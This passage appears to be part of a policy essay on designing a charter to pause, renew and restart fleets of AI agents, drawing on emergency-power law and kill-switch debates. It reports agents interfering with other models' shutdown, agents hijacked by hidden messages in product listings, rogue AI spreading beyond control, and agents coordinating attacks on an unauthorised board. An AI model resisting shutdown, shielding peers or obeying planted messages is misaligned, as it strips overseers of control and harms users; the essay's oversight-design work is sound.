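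Even when people call a pause, with no published number to trigger it, agents could anticipate it by watching the signatures. If two of the three required signatures are visible, an agent can place hundreds of orders while the third signer is still reading the evidence. The marketplace should therefore keep signatures secret until all three are in, then enforce the pause at once.

### What if the harmful agents are outside the charter?

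The March 2020 halts also show how hard it is to stop everyone, even regulated exchanges that have rehearsed the procedure and want it to work. The stock exchanges halted more than 9,000 shares and similar securities on time. But CME, the exchange where S&P 500 futures trade, did not receive the automatic halt messages. Its staff joined a conference call and stopped trading by hand, about a minute late each time. About 4,400 contracts traded in those gaps, and CME let all those trades stand.

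Agents outside a charter may keep trading during a pause. Suppose 1,000 sellers' agents take orders from human customers, and a pause stops the 900 under the charter. Of the other 100, 20 belong to fraudsters who take deposits for servers they don't have. Customers can't tell which sellers are honest, so their 10,000 daily orders are spread evenly among the sellers still trading. The pause therefore increases the fraudsters' orders from 200 a day to 2,000.

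orders to fraudsters before the pause = 10,000 × 20 ÷ 1,000 = 200 a day

orders to fraudsters during the pause = 10,000 × 20 ÷ 100 = 2,000 a day

The pause stops 90% of the agents and multiplies the fraud by ten if no customers wait for it to end. Even if half of them wait, the fraudsters get 1,000 orders a day, five times as many as before. If none wait, the 80 honest outsiders each get 100 orders a day instead of 10, so they gain by staying out of the charter. The better response is to let the members keep working and have payment firms refuse to serve the 20 fraudsters.

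A government might try to cut off the outsiders' electricity instead, but Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that American officials could not do this quickly and lawfully. They would first have to find the computers, and in two recent cases backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Some computers would also be abroad, as Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out in NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help*. She expects emergency shutdowns to solve some problems but not all. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers options that might remain if a catastrophic AI had spread around the world. They include shutting down the global internet and setting off electromagnetic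 pulses at high altitude, which suggests how bad the alternatives to a working pause could be.

A pause may also fail to stop every agent the charter binds, because some agents may interfere with the shutdown of others. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) found that all eight models tested interfered with the shutdown of other models without being told to, at rates of up to 99%.

### What if the crowd itself is the problem?

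Sometimes it hardly matters which 10% of agents carry on. Suppose a million agents each check a parts supplier's prices once a minute, but the supplier's computers can answer only 500,000 requests a minute. The computers are overloaded and no one can buy anything, even though no agent is misbehaving. If 90% of the agents stop, 100,000 requests a minute remain, a fifth of what the computers can handle. The agents outside the pause would have to check prices more than five times as often to overload the computers again.

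In this case a pause with large gaps works nearly as well as a complete one, and would work even if it stopped only 60% of the agents. The same is roughly true of the shopping agents' price spiral, because prices swing less when fewer agents change sellers at once.

The attack on Hugging Face falls between these examples, because the agents shared their findings on what Homeland Security News Wire calls an unauthorised message board. If OpenAI had stopped 90% of the roughly 700 attackers early, the other 70 might have been too few to get far. If it had stopped the same share later, the remaining 70 could have read everything the others had found. A pause that reaches only some agents is therefore more useful against a group that needs many agents than against one that has already pooled its knowledge.

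### What damage does stopping do?

By the time a charter covers a million agents, other people will depend on them, and a pause that is harmless at first can quickly do serious harm. Suppose a hospital's agent reorders a drug when three days' supply is left, and delivery takes two days. A 24-hour pause just before the agent places its order uses up the one spare day, and a 48-hour pause leaves patients without the drug for a day.

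Payments have similar deadlines, because a company that can't collect money on Thursday may be unable to pay its staff on Friday. Stopping defensive agents could be even worse. A charter's pause helps attackers if it stops the agents that watch for intrusions but not the attackers' own agents.

The evidence on these harms is mostly expert opinion, since nobody has tried a pause this large. Gary Barlet of Illumio told ITPro that a model's sudden disappearance could disrupt businesses, and that officials could cause economic harm by using a kill switch too aggressively. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security expects small companies to suffer most, because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. According to an opinion article in CyberScoop, requiring kill switches would deliberately weaken banks, power grids and water systems that need to be extremely secure. That is a good reason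 to protect the switch carefully, but a weaker reason to have none, because attackers can also hijack agents that nobody can stop.

The best way to handle the danger of stopping is to prepare for it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends deciding before deployment whether a use is high-stakes and whether one failure could set off others. The charter could then require the hospital to reorder while it still has at least four days' supply, enough to cover a two-day delivery and a 48-hour pause. It could also require the hospital to have staff who can order by telephone. Defensive agents could keep permission to detect and block intruders during a pause, but an attacker who had hijacked one would keep that permission too.

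### Are narrower pauses nearly always better?

Most of these problems get smaller if a pause stops fewer agents. In *AI Kill Switches*, a short guide for policymakers published by CSET on November 12, 2026, Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues point out that a network operator can block one address or many, and that someone can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre. Broader actions may do more collateral damage. They suggest that before ordering a shutdown, officials may need to work out where the incident is coming from and how to end it with the least disruption. However, they accept that an agent that has escaped without its developer's knowledge may justify a broader stop.

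TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* argues that large organisations run thousands of models and agents, so halting them all because of one would do more damage than the incident. It recommends that organisations know exactly what each agent can access and be able to revoke its access to one system without affecting anything else. It also claims that no emergency shutdown would have prevented a flood of more than 2,000 malicious software packages that researchers attributed to OpenAI agents in May 2026. That may be true of the first package, but a pause could have stopped the later ones if someone had noticed in time.

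Tools for narrower stops already exist. Axios describes a product that can halt a single request, session or agent, or, in an emergency, a company's whole account. A-Team Insight recommends that financial firms be able to isolate a high-risk system without disabling unrelated services. The blockchain record also offers some support for narrower stops, since narrow interventions did no worse than broad ones.

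The argument depends on knowing which agents to stop. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga called this the hard part when commenting on a kill switch from CrowdStrike, another security company, in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. Suppose a hidden message doubles the number of infected agents every minute, and the marketplace needs five minutes to identify each one. At any moment, the marketplace has identified only the agents that were infected five minutes ago, when there were 1/32 as many, so freezing them stops about 3% of the infected agents and barely slows the spread. Starting from ten agents, the message could reach a million in about 17 minutes. If the number doubled only once an hour, the marketplace would have identified about 94% of the infected agents at any moment, and a narrow freeze would work well.

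A fast-spreading message is therefore one emergency that only a global pause could contain. Another is the theft of the key that signs the agents' leases. The thief could sign leases for any number of agents. Gateways could not tell these leases from legitimate ones, so they would have to refuse every lease until the renewal service had a new key. A price spiral might also require a global pause if the agents moved to another market whenever one paused; otherwise, pausing the one market would be enough.

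Such emergencies are probably rare, so narrower pauses are better in the great majority of cases. Even in an emergency, the marketplace needs the global pause only until investigators can tell which agents are dangerous. Once they have found the agents that read the hidden message, they can freeze those and let the hospital's agent order its drugs.

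## Who may end a pause, and how does a fleet restart?

The charter must specify who decides when investigators know enough for the rest of the fleet to resume work. If a pause lasts until someone manages to lift it, a few trigger holders have in effect banned every agent without a vote, but if it ends too soon, the infected agents will go back to buying memory chips.

Emergency powers in national constitutions raise the same problem. Johnson argues in *Permanent Emergency* that constitutions set out in detail who may declare an emergency and how, but are mostly written on the assumption that the emergency will end.

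### Rome's six-month dictators

The Roman Republic had unusually clear rules for emergency power. Bruce Ackerman, a legal scholar, explains in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) that in a crisis the Senate could propose that the consuls, Rome's two chief executives, appoint a dictator with vast military and police powers. A consul could not appoint himself, so he had a good reason to refuse unless the danger was real. The dictator served for at most six months, could not extend his term, and depended on the Senate for money. Rome had about ninety dictators in three centuries, and Ackerman reports that none broke the time limit.

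The formal rules may not fully explain why Roman dictators stayed under control. Van den Berge argues in *Aims and Methods of Legal History* that informal restraints kept them in check. If so, copying the rules can't be expected to produce the same results in a marketplace of strangers, which has few shared customs to back them up. But the marketplace's gateways can enforce a time limit automatically, which nothing in Rome could do.

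### Ackerman's rising majorities

A fixed time limit is risky if the danger outlasts it. Poland's constitution allows an emergency of up to 90 days and one extension of up to 60 days, after which the emergency must end even if the threat remains. Ackerman thinks this invites officials to break the law when they still face a real threat. Lido's fixed 21-day pause could cause a similar problem if a repair took longer.

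He proposes making an emergency steadily harder to continue. The executive could act alone for a week, or two if the legislature was not in session. A simple majority of legislators could then extend the emergency for two or three months. Extending it for another two months would require a 60% majority, the two months after that 70%, and every later extension 80%.

The rising requirement gives ever smaller minorities a veto. Leaders who know they will soon need their opponents' votes have a reason to use their powers cautiously from the start. The requirement also helps legislators who fear looking weak, because they can support the emergency at first and later say that voting for it twice was enough.

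South Africa has a simple version. After the first extension of a state of emergency, each further one needs the votes of 60% of all members of the National Assembly. Ackerman argues for adding higher thresholds because, when he wrote, the African National Congress held 266 of the 400 seats, or 66.5%, and could have renewed an emergency indefinitely without any other party.

Israel shows what can happen without them. Its state of emergency has been in force since 1948, and a simple majority can renew it for up to a year at a time. JNS's *Israel’s state of emergency extended for a year* reports that one renewal passed 29 to 7, with two abstentions and 82 members absent. A later renewal, in November 2026, passed 8 to 1, according to JNS's *Knesset votes to extend longstanding state of emergency*.

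Both votes would have passed Ackerman's highest step if only votes for and against counted, since 29 of 36 is 81% and 8 of 9 is 89%. But 29 is only 24% of the parliament's 120 members, and 8 is less than 7%. A rising majority therefore has to be a share of all members, as in South Africa, to have any effect when few members vote.

Renewal may have become routine in Israel partly because some laws are valid only during the emergency, which Elem and Talmon identify as an incentive to keep renewing it. A charter should therefore never make a permanent rule depend on a pause. Temporary rules can also become permanent. Johnson describes how France wrote several emergency powers into ordinary law before ending a two-year emergency in 2017. Under Canada's Emergencies Act, orders made under a declaration of emergency expire with it, though a legislature can always pass them again.

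### Can any rule bind people in a real emergency?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* (2010), Schmitt, a German legal theorist who sided with the Nazis after 1933, argued that nobody can foresee what an extreme emergency will require, so the law can at best name the person who decides. He held that whoever is actually able to suspend the law is the sovereign, whether or not the constitution mentions them.

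One reply to Schmitt is that many democracies seem to have nobody who could suspend the law altogether, and it would be strange to conclude that they have no legal order. Ackerman adds that most modern emergencies, unlike the kind Schmitt had in mind, don't threaten to replace the government. A terrorist attack can kill many people without posing that threat, so nobody needs unlimited power to respond to it.

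*States of Emergency as a Script for Undermining Constitutional Government* (Scheppele, 2023) examines what governments have done in emergencies, using case studies that the International Commission of Jurists prepared in the early 1980s. Scheppele finds that emergencies produce immense quantities of law, because a state that changes course needs new instructions. This counts against Schmitt's picture but is not very reassuring, because governments often used those laws to weaken courts and detain opponents, and the laws tended to outlast the threat. In 1962, for example, Colombia's parliament made permanent all the temporary emergency decrees of 1949 to 1958.

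Canada offers better evidence that rules can bind. In February 2022 its government declared an emergency over border blockades and a convoy of protesters in Ottawa. The Federal Court of Appeal's *2026 FCA 6* (2026) held that the government had exceeded its legal authority because it had not shown reasonable grounds to believe a national emergency existed. The ruling came almost four years after the declaration. Review that slow might discourage future abuse, but it could not shorten a pause of a few hours.

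Schmitt is right that a charter can't list every emergency, so it should concentrate on who decides and for how long. His definition also points to the people who can change the gateways' software, since they could suspend the charter regardless of its text. Changing that software during a pause should therefore require signatures from several organisations.

### Six rules for ending a pause

A charter could turn this experience into the following rules:

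1. A pause ends automatically at a stated time unless a separate council renews it.
2. Nobody who can call a pause sits on that council.
3. Each renewal needs a larger share of the council, and an absent member counts as a vote against.
4. The people who call a pause publish their reasons immediately.
5. An independent review follows every pause.
6. Nobody who calls a pause in good faith is personally liable for the losses.

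The council also needs good information. Ackerman warns that requiring ever larger majorities tempts leaders to hide their mistakes, since they need their opponents' votes. He would therefore give opposition parties most of the seats on the oversight committees, with immediate access to every document. The charter could similarly give the operators losing the most money a right to see all the evidence. The published reasons can temporarily leave out a few details, such as the exact wording of a hidden message that others might copy.

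Before the government extends an international or war emergency, Canada's law also requires it to review every order made under that emergency and drop or amend those that are no longer necessary. A council that did the same before extending a pause might let the hospital's drug-ordering agent return hours before the rest of the fleet.

According to the Attorney General of Canada's court filing, *AGC* (2022), the government must call an inquiry within 60 days of revoking an emergency. Ackerman wants an inquiry led by the opposition, with a public report within a year. A marketplace could probably finish its review in a few weeks, and should, because the same trigger holders may soon face another emergency.

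### One afternoon, vote by vote

Suppose the charter now has 100 trigger holders, and any five of them can pause the whole fleet of a million agents for two hours. A council of 40 can renew the pause for two hours at a time. The first renewal needs the support of 50% of its members, the second needs 60%, and each one after that needs 70%. At 2 p.m., agents again start buying memory chips that nobody wants.

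| Time | What people know | Votes needed | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 p.m. | Chip orders have risen twentyfold, and nobody knows why | 5 of 100 trigger holders | 5 |
| 4 p.m. | The orders come from agents that read a hidden message in a product listing | 20 of 40 council members | 33 |
| 6 p.m. | Records show that 40,000 agents received the message, but gateways can't yet block them separately | 24 of 40 | 27 |
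| 8 p.m. | Gateways can now block those 40,000 | 28 of 40 | 22 |

The pause ends at 8 p.m. even though 55% of the council wanted to continue. If a simple majority could have extended it, 960,000 agents would have stayed idle because of 40,000 that the gateways could already block.

The 22 might have been right. Requiring rising majorities to continue a pause also makes it easier for someone to deliberately release the danger. To end the pause at 4 p.m., an attacker would have had to bribe 21 council members or knock them offline, but by 8 p.m. 13 would have been enough. The council therefore needs deputies and a second way to vote.

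Two-hour renewals suit an emergency that investigators can understand in an afternoon. They would be impractical for a long halt like THORChain's, which lasted 39 days and would have needed 467 of them. Ackerman's steps last months because public fear takes time to fade, whereas the danger from a software fault may remain until someone repairs it. A better charter would lengthen each renewal as the required majority rises, perhaps from two hours to a day and then a week.

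Five trigger holders could also get around the rising requirement by calling a new pause at 8:01 p.m., which would return it to 5%. Ackerman closes this loophole by lowering the requirement for a new emergency only gradually, on the same schedule by which it rose. This works less well for agents, because the response to an unrelated attack at 8:30 p.m. would then need the support of 70% of the council. The charter could instead bar anyone who has signed a pause order from signing another until the review is over. Even if all 100 holders took part, they could then call at most 20 pauses in a row, or 40 hours in total.

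### Restarting a million agents

Automatic expiry conflicts with a careful restart. If the pause ends at 8 p.m., the marketplace has no authority to hold anyone back at 8:05. The charter should provide for a restart period after every pause, with its own limit of, say, four hours. Without that limit, a slow restart could extend the pause without a vote.

Before an agent acts again, its software has to check what changed while it was stopped. Suppose a company's agent was about to order four servers at 2 p.m. By 8 p.m. the price may have risen, the spending limit may have changed, or the purchasing manager may have bought the servers by telephone. The agent should reread its instructions and limits, resolve any payment whose outcome is unknown, and cancel every order whose deadline has passed. It should ask the manager to confirm any large orders that remain. Short expiry times help prevent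 duplicate orders, because the agent can't use a purchase authorisation that expired at 5 p.m. to buy a second set of servers at 8 p.m.

Each agent also needs a new lease. The renewal service can withhold the lease until the operator confirms having made these checks and installed any repair.

The agents should then return in stages:

- **8:00 p.m.** 1% of the 960,000 agents, or 9,600, including those that hospitals depend on
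- **8:15 p.m.** 10%
- **9:00 p.m.** 50%
- **10:00 p.m.** everyone except the suspects

The small first stage is a test for infected agents that investigators missed. If they missed one and the number doubled every minute, restarting the whole fleet at once would leave all 9,600 infected in under 14 minutes. With a small first stage, investigators would see the chip orders before the second stage began, and 99% of the healthy agents would still be safe. If the number doubled only once an hour, a 15-minute stage would reveal almost nothing, so the length of a stage should depend on how fast the trouble spread the first time. The power to return to an earlier stage should end with the restart period.

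Even healthy agents can overload shared services when they all come back with work to catch up on. Suppose the payment firms normally receive 300,000 orders an hour and can process 400,000. Six hours of pause leave 1.8 million orders waiting, and new ones keep arriving:

time to clear the queue = waiting orders ÷ (capacity − new orders per hour)

1,800,000 ÷ (400,000 − 300,000) = 18 hours

If the checks cancel a third of the waiting orders, the time falls to 12 hours. If the agents submit everything at once, the restart could take much longer, because many requests will time out and the agents will send them again, using up capacity that other orders need. The gateways should therefore release the waiting orders at no more than 100,000 an hour. An agent whose request fails should wait a random time before retrying, and longer after each failure. Someone also has to adjust the automatic alarms,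 or the rush of delayed orders may look like an attack and trigger another market stop.

The 40,000 suspects need a different restart procedure, because their saved memory may contain the hidden message. Their operators should restore a copy of each agent from before it received the message, or restart it with an empty memory. Each agent should then pass a test in isolation. Until the restart is complete, the marketplace should also refuse new registrations, so that nobody can bring a suspect back under another name.

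Some of the 40,000 agents will be harmless, because an agent can read a message without obeying it. For their operators, an open-ended suspension amounts to a ban without a vote, which the charter was meant to prevent. Each suspension should therefore also have an expiry date and allow a quick appeal to a human.

### Who pays for a mistaken pause?

Under Canada's Emergencies Act, ministers, officials and people who provide services under emergency orders can't be sued for what they do in good faith, but the state remains liable. The Act also requires reasonable compensation for anyone who suffers loss because of an emergency measure. In return, the person gives up the right to sue the state over that loss. Anyone who thinks the amount is too low can appeal to a judge.

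The same division would suit a charter, with a common fund spreading the cost of a mistaken pause among everyone the pause is meant to protect. If five trigger holders had to pay for every mistaken pause themselves, they would wait until they were certain, which is usually too late. Without any compensation, the losses would fall on whichever operators were busiest at the time.

The fund need not be large if mistaken pauses are short. If each of 100 holders has a 1% chance of a false alarm each day, as assumed earlier, five or more would raise one on the same day about once every 290 days. If a full day's pause costs the marketplace's sellers $1 million, a two-hour pause costs about $83,000. Two-hour pauses at that frequency would cost around $105,000 a year, or $116 for each of 900 sellers. Six-hour pauses would cost three times as much, and the fund would also need money for outsiders,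 such as a hospital that had to buy a drug elsewhere at short notice.

Compensation should cover documented losses up to a limit, since operators who expected full payment would have little reason to prepare for a pause. Compensation for justified pauses is harder to settle. The Canadian Act compensates people whether or not the emergency was real, but a marketplace might be unable to afford that after a long emergency. It could reserve the fund for mistaken pauses and for outsiders, and recover what it can from whoever caused the emergency.

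Good faith needs a definition that an arbitrator can apply. A reasonable one is that the holder honestly believed the evidence recorded at the time and disclosed any way they stood to profit from the pause. A holder would keep the protection even if they turned out to be wrong, but would lose it and have to repay the fund if they had secretly bet on the market stopping.
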